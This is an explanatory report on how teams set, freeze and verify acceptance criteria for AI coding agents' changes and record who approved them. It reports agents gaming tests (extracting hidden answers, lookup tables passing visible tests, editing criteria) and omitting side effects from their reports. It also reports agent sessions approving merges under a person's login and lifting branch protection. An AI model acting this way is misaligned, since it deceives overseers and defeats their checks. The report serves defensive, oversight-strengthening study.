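People rarely write all of this by hand. In spec-driven development, the agent drafts a specification or plan, and a person approves it before the agent writes any code. GitHub's Spec Kit, for example, moves from a specification to a plan, then to a list of tasks, and then to code. Many tools offer a lighter version called "plan mode", in which the agent proposes a plan before editing, as the shop's agent could. The practice is new and has spread fast. Agarwal and colleagues found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, and 92% of the files first appeared in 2026.

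The most careful drafting works like an interview. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the agent asks one question per message and records each decision along with the alternatives the user rejected. The user must approve each document in words before the next stage begins. *SWE-Clar* (2026) warns its questioning agent that existing behaviour is evidence of what a client wants, but not proof. For example, the shop's service rounds up today, but perhaps nobody chose that behaviour.

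In the loosest cases, the person contributes almost nothing to the specification. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found 27 prompts that asked an agent to write a specification, the shortest of which was "you can write the spec". Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, and most of those who used the tools rather than building them read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. A person who skims the specification misses the best chance to catch a misunderstanding before the agent carries it into the code and tests.

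Agarwal and colleagues advise people to write or approve the acceptance criteria themselves, even when agents produce everything else. This seems the right use of limited attention, because the head of payments can properly read three criteria in a few minutes, but not a long plan full of function names.

### Does approval catch misunderstandings?

There are plausible reasons to write a specification first, but there is little evidence that approving one catches misunderstandings. The closest experiment, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), had 24 people use an agent for spreadsheet tasks, such as making a household budget, with and without a plan mode. In plan mode, the agent asked questions first, and participants answered 88 of 99. With planning, 14% of their requirements emerged after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41% without it.

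The questions brought out requirements earlier, but the finished spreadsheets differed little. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the agent's first plan, so the questions probably helped more than the approval step. The study could not measure how many misunderstandings the plan mode prevented, because household budgets have no single right answer. Its participants were also not software teams.

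Making an agent plan before it acts seems to achieve little if nobody approves the plan. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tested three models on incomplete instructions, both with and without a planning step, and no person approved the plans. With planning, the share of tasks completed in full stayed at 3.1% for one model and fell for the other two, from 21.9% to 17.2% and from 25.0% to 21.9%. The planning agents often stopped exploring too early and wrote plans that covered only part of the task.

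Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 real problem reports from open-source projects and found that about a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some inputs. Giving the model a correct formal specification, written in a logical language that software can check, raised the share of problems it solved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of those specifications passed an audit, and the usual fault was that they specified only part of the required behaviour.

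An ordinary team should probably expect less than that 10-point gain. The researchers' system could see the known fix when it wrote the correct specifications, and no team has that fix at the start of a job. A structured specification in ordinary English, which most teams would write, did not remove the faults that tests missed. Still, the comparison suggests that a specification helps when it contains correct information the agent would otherwise lack, and that simply having a specification is not enough.

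Some agent-built specifications seem to help. *CodeSpec* (2026) describes an agent system organised around executable specifications. It reports that the system had a pass rate of 49.9% on 200 feature-building tasks, compared with 41.1% for Claude Code on the same underlying model. The system fully solved 28 of the tasks, compared with Claude Code's 23, at an average cost of 16 cents rather than 10.

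Evidence from working projects is weaker still. Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications in 114 public repositories. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top-scoring third and 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so the better specifications may belong to larger, better-run projects. Results for bug density were mixed, and the researchers treat the associations as a source of hypotheses.

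Claims about speed and cost also conflict. Microsoft (2026) promises "faster delivery with better alignment" from writing specifications first. Smékal found that cutting a full specification down to a bare user story raised the cost of a run by 29.7%. This favours detailed specifications, but the figure excludes the cost of writing them. One team quoted by Agarwal and colleagues found that specification-first runs used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI firms charge for) and took about twice as long, and after months of use the team could not show that the code had improved. Smékal also found no credible effect on the share of tasks solved, but four of his five tasks were so easy that the model solved them at least 98% of the time.

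Most of the practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues found that specifications made agents more reliable, although they could not separate this from improvements in the models. None of these studies compares professional teams that approve specifications with similar teams that do not. For the shop, the better argument for specifications is that writing the criteria revealed, before the agent had written any code, that finance had never decided who keeps the odd cent.

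### Freezing the criteria and changing them

Once the head of payments has approved the criteria, nobody should edit them while the agent works. Like the AI reviewer's instructions, they belong in a file that the agent can read but not edit. Otherwise, the agent could get "always round down" accepted by changing $3.34 to $3.33 in the first criterion and deleting the second.

People also change the intended outcome after work begins. In the nine pieces of work that Abdo and Brom studied, the undeclared changes came mostly from their own requests in the middle of a round and from the computing environment. The workflow had no rule for amending the task list during a round, so the main agent improvised numbered amendments, which Abdo and Brom approved. The consultancy Thoughtworks warns that when people make such changes only in chat, an agent that compresses its history during a long job may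 retain the original plan better than a later correction. The agent can then report that it has finished, based on a plan its user has abandoned.

People can still change their minds legitimately after the statement is frozen, but they have to do so openly. Suppose customer service objects that a customer who returns one mug will now get $3.33, a cent less than last week. The head of payments agrees that the shop should add the odd cent to the first refund instead of the last. The agent pauses, and the team writes version 2 of the statement, in which the three refunds are $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33. The first refund is now rounded up again, which the original request forbade. The second criterion stands, since the total is still $10.00. The head of payments approves the new version, the agent changes the code, and the team checks the work again from the start, because the earlier results were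 for different code and a different target.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that tools display such revisions as a line-by-line comparison, so that the person approving them can see exactly what changed. *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, includes a rule that teams correct the written prompt before the code. Salesforce's workflow followed a similar order when its engineers decided what should happen when a user disconnects a field from its data source. They chose to clear the whole value, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow updated the success criteria and tests before the agent continued. A revision like this changes the criterion for all later work, whereas letting one failing change through would need a waiver.

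### When requirements emerge during the work

Programmers have long objected that nobody knows exactly what they want until they see working software. Interviews by Agarwal and colleagues support this objection. Participants revised their specifications as the software took shape, and those who began with only a vague idea sometimes built a prototype first. A team that tries to fix every requirement of a large system in advance will probably commit to many mistaken ones.

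The solution is to fix the criteria for less work at a time. If a task takes the agent an afternoon, its criteria need to hold only for that afternoon, and the team can agree to reconsider them once it has a working version. If the idea is still vague, the team can ask the agent for a prototype that nobody intends to merge, and write the criteria from what it learns. This takes much less effort than it did when a person had to write the prototype. Fixing criteria in stages suits exploratory design less well, because the criteria may specify little beyond what the agent must not touch, and a person has to judge more of the result at the end.

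Even the refund change could produce a surprise. Suppose the team tries the new code on real orders and finds a customer who bought a pack of 30 cards for $10.00 and has already returned 29 of them. The old service rounded each refund up to 34 cents, so the shop has paid back $9.86. If the shop pays the usual 33 cents for the last card, the refunds will total more than the price, but if it pays the remaining 14 cents, the refund will be far more than a cent below the card's share. No code can satisfy the second criterion for this order, and nobody could reasonably have expected the head of payments to foresee it. The head of payments decides that the shop will absorb the loss, and version 3 applies the criteria only to orders whose first return comes after the release.

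## What evidence should be required before acceptance?

The shop now has approved criteria for its refunds and has to decide what evidence would show that the agent's code meets them. Most teams start with tests, but the people responsible for the code might still refuse a change that passes every test.

### How often do maintainers refuse changes that pass?

In March, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether project maintainers would merge code changes written by AI agents. Agents running on five models had written the changes for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of SWE-bench in which tests grade each fix. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 of the changes across three open-source projects and decided whether they would merge each one. Most of the changes had passed the tests. METR did not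 tell the maintainers whether a person or an agent had written each change.

Maintainers' verdicts vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this figure, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test score, and the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some refusals were about style or a project's conventions. In other cases, the change broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

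Applying the figure of one half to today's agents would be a mistake. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each agent had one attempt, whereas a human author usually revises after feedback. The maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The reasons for refusal will probably persist after the rate changes, because tests rarely measure whether code suits a project and only check behaviour that somebody thought to test.

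### When agents exploit the tests

An agent can also pass a test in a way the test's author did not intend. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

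METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. A team that checks only whether the tests passed in effect counts cheating as success.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming tasks. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features. Every leading agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. In the most extreme case, an agent was asked to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agent instead wrote a program that looked up the visible tests' expected outputs in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible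 tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the procedure for choosing the best version selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call any such gap "reward hacking", but *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not by itself prove cheating. Reserving the term for cheating seems fairer. The shop would refuse the code either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the expected answers from the agent prevents a lookup table, but does not help when features don't fit together.

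Adding more visible tests does not reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. The worst gaps also grew with program size, by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, so a one-line refund edit carries less risk of a large gap than a new payment system. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

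### What each kind of evidence can establish

Tests the agent wrote show at most that the code matches the agent's reading of the task, and often less. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. About half of those that changed code also changed tests. Of the pull requests that changed both, only 35.9% in Java and 22.5% in Python increased coverage, which measures the share of the changed code that tests run, not whether they check the results.

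A test may also pass whether or not the fix is there. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged fixes that agents claimed had made software faster. They could run the fix's own tests on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those the old code passed too. One test allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code finished in about 0.041 milliseconds. The shop could easily make the same mistake. Under the latest criteria, the first returned mug earns $3.34, the same amount the old service paid, so a test that returns one mug passes on both versions.

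An agent's tests can make its mistakes harder to undo. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) simulated removing 2,717 unnecessary edits made by agents. In 617 cases (22.7%), the agents' own tests failed once the edit was removed.

**Tests shown to fail on deliberately broken code** are better evidence, because the team knows they can detect at least those faults. The shop could make three broken copies of the refund service: one that rounds every refund up, one that drops every fraction of a cent, and one that adds the extra cent to the last refund instead of the first. The one-mug test misses the first fault, and a test that checks only the $10.00 total misses the third. A test that expects $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33 catches all three. It gives no information about faults nobody thought to introduce, such as a changed tax report.

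**Tests the agent never saw** make memorising the answers much harder. METR's *Research Update* (2025) kept its test cases from the agent for this reason. Leaving the tests out of the prompt is not enough to hide them, because GPT-5.6 Sol packaged exploits in its submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Hidden tests often catch faults that the agent's own testing missed. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studied 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B in which the agent's testing had produced a pass. Even when the agent had run the right test file, 28% of its fixes failed the hidden tests. But hidden tests cover a limited number of cases, and they inherit any mistake in the criteria. If finance had wrongly decided that customers may occasionally lose a cent, hidden tests based on that decision would have accepted the loss.

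**Security scans** search code for known kinds of weakness, exposed passwords and outside packages with published faults. They are quick and cover every line, but they can't check the code against what the shop intends. One of the merged speed fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran changed which requests a permission check allowed. A scanner could easily miss such a change because it may not resemble a known weakness.

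**A second model's review** can catch misreadings and awkward code that no test covers, although models often miss the same faults. Its value depends heavily on the reviewer. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) developed a series of AI code reviewers, and only the one that scored highest against known answers separated failing patches from passing ones. A team can test a reviewer in the same way, using old changes whose outcomes the team already knows. Checking whether a reviewer agrees with people is a weaker test. In 33 of 40 pairs, an AI judge in the study by Qi and colleagues picked the fix that maintainers had merged. But only 18 of the 30 merged fixes that the researchers re-ran met their standard for delivering an improvement.

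**A trial release to a few users** exposes the code to real customers and load, but it can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 1,000, a trial of 500 orders has about a 61% chance (0.999<sup>500</sup>) of including no affected orders. With 3,000 orders, the chance falls to about 5%. Someone also has to notice the fault, and few customers would report a missing cent. A one-week trial would not reach the quarterly tax report. Because the trial puts the change into use, someone has to accept the risk to those customers first.

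**A person's check against real data** finds cases that nobody would think to invent. The team discovered the customer with 29 returned cards by trying the new code on real orders. Finance could run last month's returns through both versions and examine every refund that differs. This is probably the best evidence that the tax figures are unchanged, if the person checking knows what the figures should be and has time to look. Because the check uses past orders, it can't show what will happen when the shop starts selling in Japan.

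**Signed build records** can show that the program on the shop's servers came from a particular version of the code, which is useful after an attack, but they don't show that its refunds are right. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose extending such records to the agent's work. Both work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases. Their signed record links a commit to the agent sessions that affected it, and includes the model, the tools, the accountable owner and a digest of each session's log (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the log does).

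A valid signature shows who produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, it does not show that the record is complete or true. Their design therefore keeps the logs and the signing key out of the agent's reach and blocks any change whose record is missing. To enforce that block on GitHub, a check that finds no record has to report a failure, because GitHub counts a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied. The paper does not report the design in operation.

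### When is the evidence enough?

A pile of passing results can still leave a gap. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, published in September, offers a way to find it. The model is a ladder that evidence has to climb before a change may take effect. For the refund change, the steps would be:

1. **Present:** a file of test results exists.
2. **Structurally complete:** the file has every expected field, such as which tests ran and how each one ended.
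3. **Sufficient:** the evidence covers every property the shop requires.
4. **Admissible:** the evidence belongs to this exact version of the code and the approved criteria, is still current, and comes from a sufficiently independent source.
5. **Eligible for this gate:** the right person has approved this step, such as the merge, and the team has dealt with known risks and exceptions.
6. **Effect-authorised:** immediately before the merge, the system confirms that the code, the rules and the approval still match.

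Each step depends on the ones before it, but completing one does not guarantee the next. Many teams stop at the second step, where a well-formed report full of passes looks convincing.

The rule for sufficiency is the most useful part of the model. Let *R* be the set of properties that a change must have. For each passing item of evidence *e*, let *T*(*e*) be the properties it claims to establish, limited to those that the organisation trusts its source to establish. The evidence is sufficient when

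*R* ⊆ *T*(*e*₁) ∪ *T*(*e*₂) ∪ … ∪ *T*(*e*ₙ)

and no relevant item reports a failure or an error. In words, every required property needs passing evidence from a source trusted for that property, with nothing contradicting it. For instance, a unit test cannot establish that a person with authority approved the change.

The shop's first attempt might produce these results:

| Required property | Source trusted for it | Result | Covered? |
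|---|---|---|---|
| Three mugs returned one at a time earn $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33 | Tests the agent cannot see or edit | All three amounts are right | Yes |
| Each refund is within a cent of the item's share, and the total is exact | A program that generates random orders | All 100,000 orders pass | Yes |
| The service calculates a refund within 200 milliseconds for 500 items | Timing runs on the test server | 140 milliseconds in one run, 230 in another | No |
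| Last quarter's tax figures are unchanged | Finance's comparison of the old and new reports | Finance has sent nothing, but the agent's test of the report passes | No |

The agent's tax test passes, but it checks only that the report still has its four columns, so it would pass even if every figure were wrong. The shop trusts only finance's comparison for the figures, and the agent's test cannot replace that comparison. The timing result is also inadequate, because one of the runs was slow and under Koch's rule a pass does not cancel a failure. The team has to find out why that run was slow rather than keep only the 140-millisecond run.

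The 100,000 random orders also fall short of proof because they don't include every possible order. The shop can reasonably treat them as enough evidence, and the head of payments then accepts the small chance of an untested exception as part of the risk.

The rule depends on people matching properties to sources well. If the shop trusted any test with "tax report" in its name, the agent's test would count. Koch also says the model cannot catch mistaken requirements. The published software shows that a computer can apply these rules to worked cases, but Koch has no results from production and does not claim that the model reduces defects. The paper proposes a field study to test whether it does.

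### Tying evidence to one exact version

Evidence describes the code that somebody tested, so it should carry that version's identifier, and a later edit should void it. The simplest failure happens when the agent changes the code after an approval. On GitHub, administrators can guard against this by turning on a setting that dismisses earlier approvals when new commits arrive. A less obvious failure leaves the approved file untouched:

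1. On Monday, the refund code passes every check.
2. The head of payments approves it, and the system records the digest of the file that contains the refund rule.
3. On Tuesday, another team edits a settings file that the refund service also reads. Every refund now receives the odd cent, instead of only the first.
4. On Wednesday, the deployment system compares the refund file with the recorded digest, finds a match and deploys the latest code.
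5. The next customer to return three mugs one at a time receives $10.02.

A sound approval can become outdated without any forgery when someone later edits another file that the same process reads. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, shows that such edits are common. He examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories, chosen because each had a file that someone might approve and other files that the same process reads. Of the 542 commits that changed any of these files, 296 changed only the other files, all in ordinary development. In one demonstration, a one-line edit to a settings file lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check on the approved file still passed.

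For a single change, the remedy is to approve a whole commit, which covers every file, and deploy exactly that commit. Any later edit then ends the approval, even a spelling correction on the help page. This is tolerable for the refund change, which will go live once, but it doesn't work for approvals meant to last for weeks. For those, Hossen proposes recording a digest of every file that the process reads. In his sample, about one commit in ten would then need a new approval.

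Listing the files is difficult. Hossen's own audit confirmed only 8 of 30 draft lists without changes. Two coding agents listed every relevant file in the workspace in 59 of 62 runs, but in two of the other three runs they approved a deployment without listing any of the files that described what it would create. The records of those two runs looked no different from the rest. Hossen concludes that the gate should compute the digest itself and check the list against a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of what it read.

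Where the tests run also matters, because an agent's working folder can contain files that affect the results but are not part of the commit. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, would have the test system copy the commit into a fresh folder that the agent cannot write to, run the tests there, and record the identifier of the files it used. The recipient would compare that identifier with the commit it is about to merge. If the tests failed later in the run, the earlier pass would no longer count.

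Evidence can go stale even if the code stays the same. The shop might update an outside package or replace the test server, and it has already revised its criteria twice. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) treats evidence as fresh only if every item it depended on still has the same version. If a version has changed, the evidence is stale, and if the system cannot determine whether one has changed, the evidence's status is unknown. The team needs new evidence in both cases. In the paper's test of 248 changes to such items, the system voided all 595 affected results and restored 570 of them by rerunning the checks. Without the rule, old evidence remained usable after every change. Much of the extra work can therefore be automated, but a person has to repeat any check that only a person can do.

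### How much evidence is worth requiring?

Gathering evidence takes time and money, so a team should require more of it where a mistake would do more harm. Suppose the shop guesses that one refund change in 20 contains a fault that would cost $50,000 to fix, and that finance's comparison would catch half of these faults. The comparison then saves an average of 1/20 × 1/2 × $50,000, or $1,250 per change, so it is well worth $400 of staff time. If a similar fault on the help page would cost $200 to fix, the same check would save an average of only $5 per change, and the shop should leave it out.

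These inputs are guesses, and averages are a poor guide when a single mistake could be permanent. Even if a change that rewrites the table of past refunds is very unlikely to go wrong, the shop should require proof that it can restore the table from a backup. The amount of code is also a poor guide, since the one-line refund edit affects thousands of customers.

Greater harm also calls for a more independent source. Koch describes five levels:

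- the agent that did the work, in the same session
- a checker in a fresh session
- a separate reviewer with protected requirements and tests
- a reviewer with a verified identity who cannot alter the work, the rules or the criteria
- a separate, qualified person, team or organisation

An AI reviewer does not reach either of the last two levels just because it has a different prompt or model. Koch sets a minimum for each critical claim instead of one for the whole task, which saves effort. For example, the shop could ask finance only about the tax figures and let an automated service time the refunds.

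### What the accepting person should see

The head of payments cannot read every test log and should not have to. A short summary can show what the evidence covers and where it stops:

| | Refund rounding, ready for a decision |
|---|---|
| Version | Commit 4f2a, checked against version 3 of the criteria |
| Three-mug example | Passed; hidden tests, run by the test service |
| All other orders | Passed on 100,000 random orders |
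| Speed | Passed; slowest of 20 runs took 150 milliseconds |
| Tax report | Unchanged; finance compared every figure |
| Effect on real orders | 6,200 of last month's 50,000 refunds would differ, none by more than a cent |
| Earlier failures | Commit 8b1d took 230 milliseconds in one run. The agent removed a repeated database query, and all checks ran again. |
| Not tested | Orders paid partly with a gift card |
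| Agent's own account | "Refund rounding corrected, no other effects" |

The agent's account comes last because it is the weakest evidence. *RAILS* (2026) proposes a system for checking agents' work before payment. In a worked example, an agent reports "Issue resolved, no breaking changes," but the project's list of outside packages shows that the agent added one, which the task prohibited without approval. The system labels each item of evidence by its source so the reader can see which to believe. An agent may also omit a side effect from its description without intending to deceive. Qi and colleagues found that 14 of the 30 merged fixes they re-ran changed the software's behaviour in ways the description did not mention. The line about real orders therefore comes from running both versions of the code.

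The results should come from the tools that ran the checks. *Assay* (2026) describes a system that stores the command, its outcome and, where it can, the number of tests that ran. The number matters because some test commands finish without an error after running no tests. The system also keeps failed results, so the summary could include the slow run on commit 8b1d. If finance had not finished its comparison, the tax line should stay in the summary and read "missing".

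## Who may accept a change, and what shows that they decided?

The shop has the evidence for the refund change, and someone there must decide whether to put the change into use. The engineer who started the agent knows the code, a colleague from another team has offered to review the change, and the chief executive can overrule them both. On GitHub, an approval from any of them would look much like one from the head of payments. So before the agent starts, the shop has to designate an accepting authority, the person or role that may accept a stated class of changes. It also has to set up its accounts and settings so that the record shows this person made the decision.

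### What the accepting person needs

An accepting authority needs five things, and each of them rules somebody out:

| Requirement | For changes to refunds | Who would lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the consequence | Has to repay customers and explain the mistake | The colleague from another team |
| Competence | Can judge what a wrong refund rule would do to customers and the accounts | An engineer who has never worked on payments |
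| Access to the evidence | Can open the summary, the results behind it and the criteria | A chief executive who hears only that "it's all green" |
| Time | Can read the summary and ask a question before deciding | Anyone with 90 changes to approve by Friday |
| Power to refuse | Can stop the release without suffering for it | A junior engineer whose manager has promised the change for Monday |

The head of payments has the best claim to accept the change, because refunds come out of the payments budget and complaints about them go to the same department. The role requires competence in judging consequences. The head of payments cannot read the diff and relies on an engineer's review of the code and finance's comparison of the tax figures. Even an engineer who understands every line has no authority to decide that customers may lose a cent. The shop has to give the head of payments time to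 decide and the power to refuse, because a new job title alone does not provide them.

US federal practice has a similar role, the authorising official, who is the senior official who accepts the risk of running a system. DoD Cyber Exchange's *Authorizing Official/Designated Representative*, a US Department of Defense role description, lists the knowledge the role requires, including the organisation's security architecture and the authorisation process. NIST's authorisation control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires an organisation to assign this official, who must authorise the system before it starts operating. According to NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced by ATO Pathways, these officials provide budgetary oversight, so the person who accepts the risk also has some say over the money to reduce it.

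An authorising official does not rule on every edit. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) promotes ongoing authorisation, supported by continuous monitoring. ATO Pathways also gives the guidance for FedRAMP, the US programme for authorising cloud services. Under this guidance, the provider describes the types of change that would affect risk, and the official approves those types. Similarly, the head of payments could decide on changes to refund amounts and leave spelling corrections in the refund email to someone else.

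Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Farrag and Saber's *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of coding tools' documentation and terms. Farrag and Saber add that the Act does not classify coding agents as high-risk in themselves, so these articles do not oblige the shop to appoint anyone for its refund code. They could still apply to a product that an agent helps to build, if that product is high-risk.

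The American official is accountable for the outcome, while the European overseer must be trained and able to intervene. The shop needs one person who meets both requirements. A company could nominally assign either role to someone with fifty other decisions to make that day, but it would then struggle to call the oversight effective.

### Seventy-one approvals with no known decider

Choosing the right person to accept a change achieves little if nobody can tell afterwards whether that person decided. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes this problem at his company, Bashi AI, a London start-up whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protects those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of a service provider's controls. SOC 2's criterion on changes, CC8.1, calls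 for a company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. It does not require a second person to approve them, but Bashi AI chose to offer such approvals as its evidence.

Manji was the technical lead of a three-person engineering team. He ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote changes, one reviewed and approved the other two engineers' pull requests, and another merged changes. No agent had its own GitHub identity. Manji's sessions used his login, which could approve changes, merge them and alter the branch protection settings, the rules GitHub enforces on changes to a protected branch.

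Manji examined all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and associated 657 of them (84%) with agents. From 3 October, the company consistently enforced a rule that every change needed an approval from an account other than the author's and a pass on one required check. Excluding merges from a bot that updates outside packages, all 263 merges into the main branch after that date satisfied the rule. But Manji compared GitHub's records with the saved transcripts of his agents' sessions and found that for 71 of the 263 (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through his account. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried markers of an agent's work. For each of those 57, GitHub showed an author and a second person, although agents had built the change and submitted the approval.

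Manji had decided on some of those 71 changes himself and let a session pass on his decisions, and he had left others to sessions with instructions to review critically. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish who decided on any of them. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product, where an auditor would probably assume the technical lead had approved them.

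The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer told him that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer checked the drafts before posting them. This is a human decision, but GitHub records it the same way it records a session approving on its own.

### Recomputing the gate

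Manji also tested whether the rule had held at each merge, without relying on GitHub's enforcement of it. The procedure uses only records that GitHub keeps:

1. Find the last commit in the pull request.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that commit, from an account other than the author's, dated before the merge. It must be that reviewer's latest verdict, and nobody may have dismissed it.
3. Take the latest run of the required check on that commit that started before the merge. It must have finished successfully before the merge too.

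| Period and destination | Merges | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| From 3 October, main branch | 263 | 263 (100%) |
| From 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 (40%) |

Most of the early failures broke no rule, because administrators could still merge without approval. The failures in the second period are more worrying, because the team was working under the rule by then, but the login that let a session approve changes also let it suspend the approval requirement. On 29 September, a script set required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, during a security repair that the company had logged as an emergency, scripts lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it straight afterwards. Of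 the 17 merges that broke the company's rule that week, 13 received approval later and four never did. Every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session, although the transcripts would not include changes made in a web browser.

Lifting the rule also removed the protection against a faulty script. On 1 October, after a re-run of a failed job, the merge script read a pull request's overall status instead of the result of the required check. It treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests. Three of them had failed the check, and the check had not started on the fourth when it was merged. The company's log listed all four as passing. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the changes may have been sound, but an auditor who relied on the log would have wrongly believed that all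 four had passed the check.

The six later failures happened on working branches that the rule did not cover. An agent merged seven stacked pull requests in 58 seconds. For six of them, the approvals were for earlier versions and the required check had not started. The combined change still needed a fresh approval and a passing check to enter the main branch, and it got both. GitHub attributes all seven merges to Manji.

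A change can pass this test without meeting a condition the approver set. On 16 October, one engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The comment stated the condition clearly, but the gate counts only the verdict. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to fix one of them.

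The study covers one repository at a three-person firm, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, managed the two engineers he surveyed and chose which incidents to report. Claude helped with the analysis and writing, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. He suggests that having an engineer re-run the test would be a stronger check. Still, the central count is unflattering to him and comes from platform records and transcripts rather than memory. A manual check of a random sample of 15 approvals that he had traced to sessions confirmed them all. The 27% figure is weak evidence about other companies, but the cause could exist wherever an agent works through a person's login.

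### What vendors' terms and records leave open

Farrag and Saber examined 121 archived documents, some of them duplicates, to find out whether tool vendors have settled who checks a coding agent's work. The documents covered four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and the GitHub controls that apply to the tools' output, and included 18 policy documents from seven providers.

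They found that two questions get mixed up when people ask whether a human is "in the loop". One is whether the product refuses to continue until a check has happened, and the other is whether a person performs the check. The answers can combine in four ways:

| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| The product waits for it | The click that lets workflows run on an agent's pull request | Required tests, or Cursor's agent approving changes below a set risk level |
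| The product does not wait | Written advice to review before merging | AI reviewers that comment on every pull request |

"Approval required" may therefore not mean that a person has to approve the change. Even a gate that waits for a person only requires a click, and Farrag and Saber point out that a user who clicks without reading passes it as easily as one who reads. Of the 18 mechanisms they tabulated, 15 block work until the check occurs, but the vendors describe 13 of those 15 as something a customer can turn on, turn off or get permission to bypass.

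The vendors' contracts tend to make the customer responsible for checking output. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but Cursor also offers a feature that evaluates low-risk changes and records the result as an approval. GitHub's terms for individuals require the user to review, test and validate output, but Farrag and Saber found no such express duty in the three volume-customer documents they searched. Anthropic, which makes the Claude Code tool that Bashi AI used, requires both consumers and businesses to evaluate output.

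Farrag and Saber found no documented record in any of the four tools that would show a customer had performed this duty. GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review, but not whether it was an approval or a comment, and keeps the entry for 180 days. They conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody can tell from the published record who endorsed a change and why. This seems too strong about who endorsed it, because the pull request has its own list of reviews, from which Manji read each reviewer's account, verdict and time. The conclusion is fair about the reasons, since neither the audit log nor the pull request has a field for what the reviewer considered.

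These findings come from documents, and teams may behave better or worse than the documents suggest. Claims that something is missing are also fragile, as other readers overturned five of the study's eight specific claims that a vendor had documented nothing on a point. The broader claim, that no record shows a customer's check, held up in two further readings of the tools' documentation. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but it cites a peer-reviewed study of public repositories by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. About 5.5% of the merged ones showed no visible trace of interaction, and a third of the rejected ones had no observable reason for rejection. Someone may have read the code without leaving a trace, but the company would be unable to show it.

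### Does a named approver only absorb blame?

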